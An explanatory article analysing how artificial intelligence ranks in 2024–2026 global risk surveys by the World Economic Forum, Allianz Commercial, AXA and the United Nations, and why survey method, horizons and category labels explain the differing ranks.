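# Artificial intelligence in global risk rankings, and why concern about it can rise faster than recorded harm

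## What risk rankings, opinion polls and records of harm each measure

A risk ranking is an ordered list of threats that an organisation compiles from a survey panel's answers. Several insurers and international bodies publish one, and artificial intelligence (AI) has climbed in many of them. Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2026* (2026) reports that experts surveyed by the French insurer AXA put AI and big data first among emerging risks in October 2026. But *AI Risk*, an article from the German insurer Allianz, reports that the number of clearly confirmed AI losses remains limited.

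The two findings do not necessarily conflict, because they measure different things. AXA's panel judged what AI might do to society over the next five to ten years, while Allianz counted losses that its customers had already suffered and could trace to AI. One would expect a gap between the two whether the panel was exaggerating or giving a sound early warning, so the gap alone does not show which it was doing.

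### The basic terms, with a house by a river

Flood insurance for a house beside a river illustrates the basic terms. The hazard is what can do damage, here flood water. Exposure is what the hazard could damage, here the house and its contents, worth perhaps $300,000. If the owner moves uphill, the hazard remains but the exposure is gone. Probability is the chance that the water reaches the house within a stated period, such as 1 in 100 in any year. Severity is how bad the damage is when it does, for example $60,000.

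Expected loss is probability multiplied by severity, which here comes to $600 a year. When several outcomes are possible, we add the products. If a much larger flood, with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, would destroy the house, it adds another $300 to the expected loss, for a total of $900. The larger flood is a tenth as likely as the ordinary one but accounts for a third of the total, which is why people who worry about catastrophes give so much attention to small probabilities.

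Recorded harm is damage that has happened and that somebody has documented and linked to its cause. The chance that this house goes ten years without either flood is about 90 per cent. Most owners in the same position will therefore record no flood damage over a decade, even though their expected loss for that period is $9,000. A decade of records is a good guide to the risk of burst pipes, which are common, but a poor guide to the risk of floods that come once in a century.

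Records can also miss harm when its cause is unclear. If a cellar is wet, an assessor has to decide whether the river or a leaking pipe is to blame, and a loss that the assessor cannot attribute never enters the flood statistics. Allianz describes a similar "grey area" for AI. Loss records also leave out near misses. If the water stops at the doorstep, the owner files no claim but has learned something about the river. For AI, a near miss is an event in which a system behaved dangerously but no harm is known to have followed. Some databases of AI incidents include near misses and others require actual harm, so a count of incidents is not necessarily a count of injuries or losses.

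Hazard, exposure and probability are all harder to determine for AI than for floods. The hazard may be a system that makes mistakes, a criminal using a system that works properly, or a future system that people cannot control. Exposure changes as companies hand more work to AI. Researchers can use a century of river gauge readings to estimate the probability of a severe flood, but they have no comparable record for the worst outcomes of AI.

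### How likely, how bad, how soon, how worried, how important

Few surveys include a question about expected loss. Most use simpler questions, and news reports tend to describe the answers to these different questions as "the biggest risk".

The World Economic Forum, the Swiss-based organisation that runs the annual Davos meeting, asks the same people two of these questions. According to the method published with its *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), respondents first chose, from a list of 33 risks, the one they thought most likely to present a material global crisis in 2026. This question is about likelihood over a short period, and only for crises above a minimum size. Respondents then rated the "likely impact (severity)" of each risk from 1 to 7, once for the next two years and once for the next ten. The Forum averages these severity scores and does not ask separately how likely each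 risk is over those longer periods.

The wording allows two readings. A respondent who thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely but would be immense might enter a 7, for the damage if it happened, or a 3, for that damage discounted by its low probability. Either answer fits the instruction, and the average mixes the two.

AXA asks respondents for the top five risks by potential impact over the next five to ten years. Allianz Commercial, the Allianz division that insures businesses, asks about the year ahead. Its respondents name up to three risks they consider "most important" for an industry they know well, and they decide for themselves what makes a risk important.

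How important people think a threat is can differ from how soon they expect it. In the United Nations' *Global Risk Report* (2026), respondents ranked inaction on climate change as the most important of 28 risks, while 36 per cent expected a large-scale war within one year. Respondents may also judge how fast a threat is growing. In AXA's *Future Risks Report* (2025), ethical risks from the use of technology did not make the experts' top ten, but 54 per cent of the experts who selected them considered them rapidly emerging, ten percentage points more than a year earlier.

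Worry is closer to a feeling, and it may not match how a person ranks risks. In AXA's *Future Risks Report* (2026), 63 per cent of experts felt vulnerable to climate change in their daily lives, though the same panel ranked AI above it. Worry also differs from salience, which is how high an issue ranks among the things people say matter most to them. Someone may tell a pollster that AI worries her a great deal but never mention it when asked about the country's main problems. Gallup interviewed 143,459 people in 2025 for the survey described in Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026). A sample that large reduces random error, but answers about worry still don't measure probability.

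Between the 2025 and 2026 editions of Allianz Commercial's survey, respondents became much more likely to name AI as a top risk but only slightly more likely to say it was bringing their industry more risks than benefits. The share who listed AI among their top risks rose from 10 to 32 per cent, under a category that the company had renamed between editions. The share who saw more risks than benefits rose from 15 per cent in Allianz Commercial's *Allianz Risk Barometer 2025* (2025) to 19 per cent a year later, when 44 per cent still saw more benefits.

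### Why a rank is relative

A risk's rank depends on the other risks' scores as well as its own, so it can change when nothing about that risk has changed. The invented figures below show the average severity scores that a panel gives to five risks in two successive years, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Risk | Score, year 1 | Rank, year 1 | Score, year 2 | Rank, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather | 5.6 | 1 | 4.7 | 3 |
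| War | 5.3 | 2 | 5.1 | 1 |
| Disinformation | 5.1 | 3 | 4.6 | 4 |
| AI | 4.8 | 4 | 4.8 | 2 |
| Recession | 4.4 | 5 | 4.3 | 5 |

AI climbs from fourth place to second because the scores for extreme weather and disinformation fall below it, while the panel's average score for AI doesn't change. A newspaper could truthfully report that AI had risen two places, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that the experts had grown more alarmed about it. Ranks also don't show how far apart the scores are. In the second year, AI leads extreme weather by a tenth of a point, and a handful of different answers could reverse their order. If every score had risen by half a point, the ranks would have stayed the same even though the experts had become more alarmed.

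Real surveys show the same pattern. In Allianz Commercial's *Allianz Risk Barometer* (2026), climate change fell from fifth place to sixth, although 19 per cent of respondents chose it in both years. When AXA's experts in Europe and Africa moved climate change off the top of their lists in 2025, the company thought that concern about other risks had probably grown and that concern about climate had not shrunk. By contrast, the Forum's 2026 press release, as carried in Scoop's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), reports that the severity scores for the two-year horizon fell for every environmental risk, "an absolute shift, not just a relative one". A risk with an unchanged score could therefore have overtaken several of them.

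Some surveys ask respondents to weigh risks against each other. Each AXA respondent gives five points to a first choice, four to a second and so on down to one. Someone who has become more afraid of everything on the list still has only fifteen points to give. Allianz Commercial's respondents can choose at most three risks, so adding AI will often mean dropping another. The Forum's respondents can rate the severity of all 33 risks as 7. Of these three surveys, only the Forum's could show a general rise in concern.

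A risk can also rank high even if most respondents don't choose it. AI came second in the 2026 *Risk Barometer*, with 32 per cent of respondents naming it among their three choices.

### Who the experts are

The "experts" in these surveys come from very different backgrounds, and few of them are experts on AI. AXA's 2025 panel had 3,595 members in 57 countries. Of these, 82 per cent worked at AXA, mainly in risk management, and most of the rest worked in financial services. According to a note on the method, the panel includes all staff, not only those with expertise in specific areas. Allianz Commercial gathered 3,338 answers from corporate customers, brokers and trade organisations, and from underwriters, claims experts and risk consultants, some of them its own. The World Economic Forum surveys academics, business people, government officials, international organisations and civil society.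 It received 1,564 responses and used the 1,302 that took at least two minutes and contained at least one substantive answer. Of the respondents, 1,105 rated the severity of at least one risk. In a separate survey, the Forum asked more than 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies about the most severe threats to their own countries over the next two years.

None of these three organisations describes selecting its respondents for their knowledge of AI, but the answers still have value. An underwriter knows how an error in a widely used product turns into hundreds of claims, and an official may know which public services would fail first. Other surveys ask AI researchers about probabilities. These researchers know more about what the systems can do and where they break, but have no special knowledge of courts, supply chains or insurance contracts. Each group understands a different part of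 how a hazard leads to a loss, so readers of a headline saying that experts rank AI first need to know what those experts specialise in.

Respondents' jobs can also affect their answers. In 2025, 89 per cent of AXA's experts agreed that insurers have an important role in protecting people against future risks, compared with 72 per cent of the general public. This gap is unsurprising, since four out of five of the experts work for an insurer. How that background affects their view of AI is less clear. Insurance staff are used to looking for what might go wrong, and their companies sell protection against it, which could make them more concerned. They also see claims files, which so far show little harm from AI, and this could make them less concerned.

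AI's global rank also depends on how many experts come from each region, even if their opinions stay the same. Europeans made up nearly half of AXA's 2025 expert panel and ranked AI fifth, while the African members, only 128 people, ranked it second. AXA's sample of the public that year, 23,000 people in 18 countries, matched each country's population by age, gender and occupation. AXA drew its experts from its own staff and contacts and describes no comparable matching for them, so their answers cannot be generalized to all risk professionals.

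### How AI became a risk of its own

AI first appeared in the rankings as part of a broader technology category. Allianz Commercial long listed it under "New technologies", together with connected and autonomous machines. That category ranked ninth in 2020, fell as low as fourteenth in 2023 and rose to tenth in 2025. For 2026 the company renamed the category "Artificial intelligence" and kept its ranking history, and it ranked second. The World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026) shows a similar change. In 2022, respondents ranked "Adverse tech advances" eighth over the ten-year horizon. By 2026, "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked fifth, with a separate entry for frontier technologies such as quantum computing.

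These label changes make comparisons over long periods unreliable. Part of Allianz Commercial's jump from tenth to second may come from the new name, since a respondent worried about chatbots will more readily pick "Artificial intelligence" than "New technologies". Readers cannot separate that effect from a real change of opinion using the published figures, though the rise from 10 to 32 per cent looks too large for the new name alone to explain.

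The lists also divide risks into categories differently. Allianz Commercial gives misinformation as an example of AI risk, whereas the Forum lists misinformation and disinformation separately, so a manager who fears faked videos of her chief executive adds to AI's total in the first survey and possibly to another risk's total in the second. AXA's 2025 list of 25 risks had separate entries for AI and big data, smart and autonomous systems, disruptive technologies, and the ethics of technology, which could split the votes of people with similar fears. Its 2026 list had 20 entries, including a new one for social fragmentation. The Forum also revises its list. It added "Online harms" in 2024, as the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025* (2025) records, and renamed its cyber category in 2025.

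## The World Economic Forum survey: AI over two years and over ten

In the latest edition of the World Economic Forum's risk survey, published on 14 January 2026, respondents ranked AI eighth among the most likely global crises of 2026, 30th of 33 risks for severity over two years, and fifth for severity over ten. No other risk rises as many places between the two-year and ten-year lists. A journalist could accurately report that experts hardly worry about AI or that they rank it among the gravest dangers, depending on which list the journalist cited.

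### How the Forum compiled the rankings

The World Economic Forum collected answers from 12 August to 22 September 2025, so they do not reflect later developments in AI. It ranked risks for 2026 by counting the 1,302 respondents' nominations, and for the two-year and ten-year horizons by averaging severity scores. Respondents who finished the list scored each of the 33 risks twice, once for each horizon.

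A small group of worried people affects the count far more than the averages. The count includes only first choices, so a risk that everyone considers second most likely gets no votes, while a few dozen respondents who choose another risk first can lift it into the top ten. Those few dozen barely affect an average, because about a thousand other people also give a score. AI can therefore rank eighth on one list and 30th on another even if every respondent answers consistently.

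The Forum defines the AI entry broadly, as "intended or unintended negative consequences" of advances in AI for individuals, businesses, ecosystems or economies. Mass unemployment, an accident with an autonomous weapon and a flood of convincing fake videos could all count. But the threshold for severity is high. The Forum defines a global risk as something that would harm a significant share of the world's economy, population or natural resources, and it intends the severity score to reflect damage on that scale. If a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice to a few hundred people, the harm would be real and a court might record it, but a respondent following the survey's instructions would have little reason to raise AI's score.

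### What the ranks mean in people and points

About 4 per cent of respondents named AI as the most likely crisis of 2026. That is about 52 people, or between 46 and 58 allowing for the Forum's rounding. Geoeconomic confrontation, the Forum's term for governments using tariffs, sanctions and similar measures against one another, came first with 18 per cent, or about 234 people. The gaps were small further down the ranking, where the risk in seventh place also had 4 per cent, those in ninth and tenth had 3 per cent, and several below them had 2 per cent. If 20 of the 52 people had named something else, AI would have fallen to about tenth place.

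The severity scores are based on many more answers. AI averaged 3.50 over two years, a little below the middle of the scale, and 5.28 over ten. That is a large difference in points, but differences in rank can exaggerate differences in severity because many risks have similar scores. On the ten-year list, AI is fifth with 5.28 and geoeconomic confrontation is 19th with 4.57, so a gap of 14 places covers 0.71 points, or about 0.05 points per place. Even with a random sample of this size, the spread of AI's scores would leave its average uncertain by about 0.1 points either way, or roughly two places.

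AI climbs 25 places between the two-year and ten-year rankings, from 30th to fifth, the largest rise of any risk. Biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse climbs 24, from 26th to second, and its score worsens more than that of any other risk, including AI. In its press release, the World Economic Forum describes AI as having "the starkest trajectory", which is true of the ranks but not of the scores.

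### Whether AI anxiety "soars"

In the same press release, the Forum says that "AI anxiety soars". Only three editions can be used to check this, because the Forum first gave AI its own entry in the autumn 2023 survey. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* (2024) explains that AI had previously shared an entry with other frontier technologies, such as quantum computing and biotechnology.

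| Edition | Responses | AI's rank for the coming year | Over two years | Over ten years | Places between the two horizons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,490 | No separate entry | 29th of 34 | 6th of 34 | 23 |
| 2025 | Over 900 | Outside the top ten | 31st of 33 | 6th of 33 | 25 |
| 2026 | 1,302 | 8th of 33 | 30th of 33 | 5th of 33 | 25 |

AI rose one place on both the two-year and ten-year lists between the 2025 and 2026 editions, which could be due to chance. Other risks rose much further. Economic downturn and inflation each climbed eight places on the two-year list, while debt, asset bubbles and economic downturn each climbed three on the ten-year list. AI's ranks of 30th on the two-year list and fifth on the ten-year list come from the same panel in the same survey, so the difference between them is not a change over time. The gap was already 25 places a year earlier, when Zurich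 North America's *Global Risk Report spells out top risks for 2025 and beyond* (2025) described technological risks as still "under the radar".

The nominations for the coming year are the best evidence for the phrase. In the 2025 edition, AI was outside the top ten, where the lowest-ranked risks had about 2 per cent of nominations each, so its share was at most about 2 per cent. A year later it had 4 per cent, so its share had at least roughly doubled. The starting point was very low, however. The earlier panel had just over 900 members, according to the sustainability think tank IISD, and 2 per cent of that is fewer than 20 people. A rise in AI's average severity score would be more direct evidence of growing concern, but the press release doesn't give a figure for any such change.

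News reports have sometimes confused the Forum's lists. CNBC Africa (2024) reported that AI-derived misinformation topped the ranking for the next two years, but the top entry on that list covered misinformation and disinformation of every kind. The entry with "AI-generated" in its name was on the list for the coming year, where it ranked second to extreme weather. Arab News' *Geoeconomic confrontation tops global risks in 2026* (2026) reported that geoeconomic confrontation and armed conflict had both climbed eight places in a year. On the two-year list, geoeconomic confrontation had climbed eight places, but armed conflict had fallen from third to fifth.

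### Why AI ranks so much higher over ten years

The World Economic Forum suggests that AI may rank low over two years because respondents see the harm as still distant, or because they count it as part of more immediate risks such as war and misinformation. Two other possible explanations come from the survey's method. The averages may combine sharply divided opinions, and people may give almost any risk a higher score over a longer period.

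A high ten-year score for AI may reflect dangers that respondents expect much sooner, because the World Economic Forum's survey offers no horizon between two years and ten. Someone who expects serious trouble in 2029 can express this only in the ten-year score. The Forum's chapter on AI cites an estimate that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs in the United States within five years. Anyone who found that plausible could sensibly give AI a low score for two years and a high one for ten. The same chapter describes a gradual transfer of power from people to AI systems, which would also take years. Respondents were also less worried about the near term when asked about technology as a whole, with 32 per cent expecting calm or stable conditions over two years but only 18 per cent over ten.

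The three editions allow a modest test of this explanation. If respondents thought serious AI harm was approaching on a fairly fixed timetable, AI should climb the two-year list from one edition to the next. It ranked 29th in autumn 2023, when the two-year horizon ended in late 2025, and 30th in autumn 2025, when the horizon ended in late 2027. The rankings give no sign that respondents think the danger has come closer, although two years is a short period for such a test and AI's score could have risen without improving its rank.

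Although AI ranks 30th in the global two-year ranking, business leaders in some countries see it as a near-term threat. In the Forum's separate survey about national threats over the same two years, executives in three of the 116 economies ranked AI first, and those in 20 placed it in the top five. Its highest average rank in any region was fourth, in South-Eastern Asia. These answers do not contradict the global ranking, because an executive may expect AI to disrupt the local labour market long before it causes a global crisis.

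Respondents can count AI harm under other risks. Someone who fears that fake videos will swing an election can give a high score to misinformation, which ranks second over two years, and a low one to AI. Someone who fears AI-assisted hacking can do the same with cyber insecurity, which ranks sixth. The World Economic Forum's 2024 edition shows how much a label can matter. For the coming year, 53 per cent of respondents, about 790 people, selected "AI-generated misinformation and disinformation", but the same panel ranked AI's own entry 29th over two years, near the bottom of the list. The comparison is imperfect, because respondents could select up to five of 20 risks for the coming year, and many may have been thinking more about misinformation than about AI.

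This explanation works only if respondents classified near-term and long-term AI harm differently. Misinformation and cyber insecurity are also on the ten-year list, in fourth and eighth place, so if respondents had counted AI harm under those headings at both horizons, AI would rank low on both lists. They may well have classified the two differently, since the AI harms people already know, such as fake videos, have familiar names, while a loss of human control over AI fits none of the other headings. But this can't be confirmed from the rankings alone.

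**Split opinion.** An average of 3.50 could come from a panel in which half the members are terrified and half see no problem. The Forum's chart of the scores shows otherwise:

| Score for AI's severity | Over two years | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 28% | 8% |
| 3 or 4 | 47% | 20% |
| 5, 6 or 7 | 24% | 73% |

The two-year answers cluster around the middle of the scale, with only about 9 per cent at 6 or 7. Over ten years, about half of the answers are 6 or 7. If the same people answered both questions, at least 49 per cent of them must have moved from a score of 4 or below to a score of 5 or above, which is too many for a small alarmed group to account for. Still, 8 per cent gave AI a 1 or 2 over ten years. The minority with high two-year scores also helps to explain how AI came eighth for 2026 with 52 nominations, since 9 per cent of those who rated severity is about 100 people.

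**Higher scores over longer periods.** Zurich North America reports that respondents to the 2025 edition expected all 33 risks to become more severe between the two-year and ten-year horizons. In the 2026 edition, respondents expected only geoeconomic confrontation to ease. The longer period may itself explain some of the increase. An event with a 5 per cent chance of happening each year has about a 10 per cent chance of happening within two years and a 40 per cent chance within ten, so a respondent who takes probability into account should score it higher over ten years. But if everyone had scored the total harm over each period, no risk could have scored lower over ten years than over two, as geoeconomic confrontation did. Some respondents must have understood the question differently, and may have been picturing the world in ten years' time.

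However, a general increase in scores cannot explain AI's higher rank, because AI's score had to rise more than those of the 25 risks it overtook. Other slow or unfamiliar dangers, including biodiversity loss and frontier technologies, also had large increases. The risks that dominated the news in 2025 ranked lower over ten years than over two, with armed conflict falling from fifth to 12th and geoeconomic confrontation from first to 19th. AI's high ten-year rank may partly reflect a habit of associating war and trade disputes with the present and new technology with the future.

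### Data that would separate the explanations

The published scores make split opinion an unlikely main cause of AI's higher ten-year score. It remains plausible that respondents score distant risks more harshly in general, count some AI harms under other headings, or both. The Forum could test the first explanation with data it already holds by subtracting each respondent's average increase across all 33 risks from their increase for AI. If little remained, the higher AI scores would mostly reflect that general tendency. The Forum could also publish how many people gave AI a 1 or 2 over two years and a 6 or 7 over ten, which can't be worked out from the separate averages.

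The Forum would need an experiment to find out whether respondents count AI harm under other risks. It could randomly assign half of the panel to an AI entry that names AI-made misinformation and AI-assisted cyberattacks as included, and give the other half the present wording. If the new wording raised AI's two-year score a great deal but hardly changed its ten-year score, that would be strong evidence that respondents had been counting near-term AI harm under other risks. If neither score changed, the better explanation would be that respondents expect AI harm to come later.

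Expectations about timing are easier to investigate, because the Forum could ask respondents in which year, if ever, they first expect AI to cause a global crisis. It could also ask about probability and damage separately. The written comments that respondents could add in 2025 to explain their nomination for the coming year would also help. In the 2023 survey, the Forum asked anyone who gave a risk the top score of 7 which aspects of it worried them most, and the answers could show whether people who gave AI a 7 were thinking of jobs, weapons or a loss of control.

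### Age and profession

Age and profession seem to make little difference to how the panel sees AI in the near term. In the 2024 edition, no age group and none of the five professional groups (civil society, international organisations, academia, government and the private sector) placed AI in its two-year top ten. Two of the professional groups did include the concentration of technological power, then a separate entry, which is another example of an AI-related worry under a different name.

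The Forum reports broad agreement between age groups for 2026, and its commentary does not single out any group's view of AI. The differences it mentions concern other risks. Over two years, younger respondents worried more about misinformation than about geoeconomic confrontation. Over ten years, the under-30s included biological, chemical and nuclear hazards in their top ten, academics included armed conflict, and government officials included the concentration of strategic resources and technologies.

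These comparisons rest on small groups. The 2026 panel had 139 members under 30, 77 aged 70 or over, and 124 from government, and some of them did not rate severity. If the oldest group's scores for AI varied as much as the whole panel's, the group's average ten-year score for AI would be uncertain by more than a third of a point either way. Near AI's position on the list, a change of that size would shift its rank by about seven places, so a difference of two or three places between age groups would mean very little.

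### Objections to the panel and the method

One objection is that the panel comes from the Forum's own network and so reflects the concerns of a particular international elite. The Forum gives every respondent equal weight, so larger groups have more influence on the result. The 2026 panel had 495 members from business and 124 from government, and just over half of the panel was aged 50 or older. The Forum publishes these numbers along with separate rankings for each group, and it reports general agreement between professions on the most severe near-term risks. The weighting is therefore less likely to determine the top of the two-year list, but people outside the network might still see the risks differently.

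The panel's make-up also changes from year to year. Between the 2024 and 2026 editions, the share from business fell from 48 to 38 per cent, while the share from academia rose from 19 to 24 per cent. The 2025 panel was about a third smaller than either. If academics and business people rate AI even slightly differently, these changes could move AI by a place in the ranking without anyone changing their mind. The Forum could check this by recalculating each year's averages with fixed shares for each profession.

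For the 2024 edition, respondents could choose up to five risks for the coming year from a list of 20. Since the 2025 edition, they have chosen one from the full list of 33. The 53 per cent for AI-generated misinformation and the 4 per cent for AI in 2026 are therefore not comparable and do not show a fall in concern. AI's two-year and ten-year ranks can be compared across editions with more confidence, because the severity question has kept the same scale and horizons throughout and the Forum says that the basic concept of each risk has stayed broadly consistent.

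Respondents may also have given their answers little thought. The Forum's two-minute minimum is low, since a person who gave all 66 severity scores in that time would have spent less than two seconds on each. Participation also fell during the questionnaire, from 1,302 people who nominated a risk to 738 who chose ways of reducing one. Careless answers do not necessarily distort an average of about a thousand scores, because random errors tend to cancel out. But if hurried respondents relied on whatever they had recently heard about AI, their errors would all point in the same direction and distort the average more.

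The Forum's publicity is also open to criticism. It issued the press release five days before its annual meeting in Davos, when it had an obvious interest in attracting attention, and the release made a one-place rise sound like a surge. The Forum is more careful in the full report, where it says that it does not offer predictions and publishes the ranks and scores that allow readers to check the headline. A year earlier, the Forum had been more concerned about near-term AI risk than its own panel was. When AI slipped from 29th to 31st in the two-year ranking of the 2025 edition, the Forum warned against complacency because the technology was changing fast and spreading widely.

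## Rankings by the United Nations, insurers and companies

On 14 January 2026, the World Economic Forum ranked AI 30th of 33 risks for severity over two years, and Allianz Commercial ranked it second among business risks for the coming year. In September the United Nations reported that concern about AI had risen sharply since its first survey in 2024, and in October Ipsos reported that AI had risen to first place in AXA's survey of experts. Concern rose in all four surveys, though AI moved up only one place on the Forum's two-year list. The rankings range from first to 30th mostly because the organisations asked different questions.

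### Allianz Commercial: risks to a business in the coming year

AI's climb from tenth to second was the largest of any risk in Allianz Commercial's 2026 survey. AI ranked second in the Americas, in Asia Pacific, and in Africa and the Middle East, and third in Europe. It was among the top three risks for large, mid-sized and small companies, and it ranked first in seven countries, including Australia, Brazil and Mexico. A scandal in one country or trouble in one industry is unlikely to explain this pattern. The category's new name might have contributed to it, since every respondent saw the same list.

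Respondents mostly described ordinary commercial trouble. Some feared that an AI system would fail or that one error would spread through a chain of automated tasks and halt the business. Others feared lawsuits over biased decisions, or penalties under new regulations. Fake videos and leaked customer data could damage a company's reputation. The category also covers "implementation challenges", so a manager could choose it because an expensive AI project does too little to be useful, which is almost the opposite of what people usually mean by AI risk.

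Most of these losses had not yet happened. According to Allianz Commercial, most companies were still experimenting with AI, and only a small group had begun to use it across the whole business. The company's chief economist, Ludovic Subran, explained the new rank by saying that companies were adopting AI faster than governance, regulation and staff readiness were developing. Even with a one-year horizon, respondents were largely judging exposure that they expected to grow, so the rank is weak evidence of how much damage AI had already done to them.

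A risk can also matter to a company because it is expensive to manage. Some 47 per cent of respondents said that dealing with threats that AI and cyberattacks intensify needed moderate investment, and 43 per cent said it needed high investment. A firm that spends heavily on checking its AI systems and has no accidents records no loss, but its managers have good reason to list AI among their main concerns. If the checks work, higher concern will go together with lower recorded harm.

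The survey's figures on whether AI brings an industry more benefits or more risks may come from a narrower group than the ranking does. Only 1,084 people answered that question, or 32 per cent of the full panel, and the same share named AI as a top risk. Although the match could be a coincidence, it suggests that Allianz Commercial put the question only to people who had chosen AI. If so, even among respondents who considered AI one of their industry's three most important risks, more than twice as many saw a net benefit as saw a net risk. AI's second place in the ranking does not mean that companies think they would be better off without it.

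### Why AI came second in one January ranking and 30th in the other

One survey covers risks to companies, while the Forum's covers risks to the world. Suppose a manufacturer lets an AI system order its parts, and an error by the system stops production for two weeks and costs $2 million. That may be the company's worst event of the year, so its risk manager can sensibly name AI among the top three risks. If the Forum asks the same manager how severely AI will harm the world by 2028, the manager could just as sensibly give it a score of 2 out of 7. Even if five thousand companies had the same accident, they would lose $10 billion between them, or about 0.01 per cent of a world economy worth more than $100 trillion.

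The way each organisation combines its answers widens the difference. In Allianz Commercial's ranking, concern among 32 per cent of respondents was enough to put AI second. The Forum averages scores for its two-year ranking, so low scores from most respondents outweighed the concern of a minority not much smaller than Allianz Commercial's.

Part of the gap also comes from misinformation, which Allianz Commercial counts under AI in its survey but the Forum ranks separately, in second place on its two-year list. If the Forum had combined the two entries, AI would almost certainly have ranked much higher.

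The surveys' time horizons, by contrast, do not help to explain the difference in AI's rank. The Forum's respondents gave AI higher scores for the more distant future, so AI should have ranked lower in a survey about the next 12 months than in one about the next two years. Instead, it ranked higher in Allianz Commercial's 12-month survey.

News coverage can blur the distinction between risks to companies and risks to the world. CNBC ran Brewer and Handley's report on the Forum's findings under the headline *Tariffs and AI’s downside pose top global risks for business*, although the Forum's main panel had judged risks to the world. Allianz Commercial's panel had judged business risks, so a reader who saw both stories could easily have thought that two groups of executives disagreed.

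A business survey can also understate some dangers that a survey about society would include, because changes that harm society can look like progress to managers. In Allianz Commercial's survey, 40 per cent of respondents said that their companies were replacing low-skilled roles with high-skilled ones, and 49 per cent mentioned training or retraining. A manager may count the new roles as a benefit of AI, while an employee who loses a job would count the change as a harm.

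The main ranking is also a poor measure of concern about catastrophe, because it covers only the leading risks to respondents' industries in 2026. When Allianz Commercial asked separately about the most plausible extreme scenarios of the next five years, almost a fifth of respondents chose a breakthrough in quantum computing that would make current encryption obsolete. Few of them would name that as a leading risk to their industry in 2026, and someone who fears an AI disaster in the 2030s would likewise have little reason to mention it when asked about the coming year.

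### AXA: AI first among experts and second among the public

AXA asks about the next five to ten years, which is closer to the Forum's ten-year horizon, and the results are also close, with AI first in AXA's study and fifth in the Forum's. Ipsos, which produces the study with AXA, reports that experts ranked AI and big data first in 2026, up from fourth in 2025. AI had not come first in any of the previous 12 editions. Climate change came second in 2026, followed by geopolitical instability and cyber risks.

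Members of the public moved AI up further, from seventh place to second, but the public as a whole and every age group still ranked climate change first. AXA's experts mostly work for the company, so the public ranking is a useful check on theirs. In the same survey, people outside the insurance business also became more concerned about AI relative to other risks.

However, both groups answered from a changed list. When AXA shortened it, at least six of the 2025 entries disappeared or merged with others. If some of the separate technology entries were among the six, respondents who used to choose them may have moved to "AI and big data", which would have raised AI's score without anyone becoming more worried. This could account for part of the rise in both groups. It would not explain why AI overtook climate change among the experts but not among the public. Explaining that difference requires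 looking at what the two groups think.

According to Ipsos, 54 per cent of the experts who ranked AI among their top risks considered it a rapidly emerging risk, and 9 per cent believed that public authorities were well prepared for it. In Europe, only 3 per cent believed that authorities were well prepared.

The 54 per cent is less remarkable given that ethical risks from technology had the same figure in 2025 and did not reach the top ten.

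Only about one in 11 of the experts who put AI among their five greatest risks thought the authorities well prepared for it, but this figure leaves out every expert who did not choose AI. Those who chose it are probably more pessimistic about the authorities than the panel as a whole, because a person who trusts the authorities to control AI has less reason to choose it. Some may have ranked AI highly because they thought the authorities were not well prepared, since the same hazard does more damage where nobody is ready for it.

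### The United Nations: importance, timing and preparedness

For its first *Global Risk Report*, the United Nations separated several judgements that other organisations combine. In 2024 it surveyed more than 1,100 people from governments, business, civil society and academia in 136 countries about 28 risks, which it had chosen from more than 100 in over 40 earlier risk reports. Respondents judged how likely and how severe each risk was, and the UN combined the two answers into one score for importance. Respondents also estimated when each risk would do serious damage and how well multilateral institutions such as the UN could deal with it.

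In 2024, the entry that combined AI with other frontier technologies ranked 17th for importance, with a score of 31.0. Climate change inaction came first with 37.2, and a "space-based event" came last with 23.4. Scores in the middle of the list were so close that, with 1.7 more points and no change in any other score, the AI entry would have ranked tenth.

The United Nations asked respondents when each risk would have a significant negative impact on a large part of humanity. For AI and frontier technologies, 42 per cent chose 2025 to 2031, a larger share than for any other risk in that period. A new pandemic followed with 41 per cent and a breakdown of cybersecurity with 38 per cent. These answers support the explanation that the Forum's panel also expected the damage from AI to arrive between the two-year and ten-year horizons.

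AI led the list for the next seven years partly because respondents thought other dangers had already arrived. Some 84 per cent said that misinformation was already doing serious damage in 2024, so at most 16 per cent could choose a later date for it. And 42 per cent is still a minority, so the UN's respondents did not agree on when AI would cause harm on this scale.

The UN surveyed 1,300 people in 155 countries for its second report, published on 15 September 2026. One of the report's key findings is a sharp rise in concern about AI and frontier technologies, including the concentration of power they make possible, but the summary of key findings does not give AI's importance rank or the size of the increase.

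In 2024, AI and frontier technologies ranked among the ten most important risks in two of the seven regions, Eastern and South-Eastern Asia and North Africa and Western Asia. AI-related risks entered the top ten in Europe and North America in 2026, according to *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026), a UN News article republished by allAfrica. Respondents in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia became more worried about AI and about the growing power of technology companies.

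Other risks rose more than AI in the ranking for imminence, or how soon respondents expected them. Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) reports that the largest changes were rises of 16 places for large-scale war, 12 each for a global financial crisis and a collapse of supply chains, and seven for a breakdown of cybersecurity. AI is not among them. Together with the key findings, this suggests that respondents came to see AI as a more important danger but did not bring its expected date forward nearly as much as they did for war. However, the ranking is relative, so AI would have had difficulty climbing while so many other risks were climbing too.

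Headlines about the UN report mixed up these measures, as headlines about the Forum's report had. Under a title calling large-scale war the world's greatest fear, allAfrica reported that war had climbed 16 places but didn't name the ranking. The climb was in imminence, since war was already tenth for importance in 2024 and could not have risen 16 places on that list. Climate inaction still ranked first for importance.

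AI ranked 24th of 28 risks for preparedness in 2026, where first place means the best prepared. It had fallen three places since 2024, when it was the eighth-least prepared risk, equivalent to 21st place. Xinhua reports that the other technological risks also ranked low, with the concentration of power through technology 22nd, a breakdown of cybersecurity 26th and disasters from geoengineering (deliberate, large-scale intervention in the climate) 27th.

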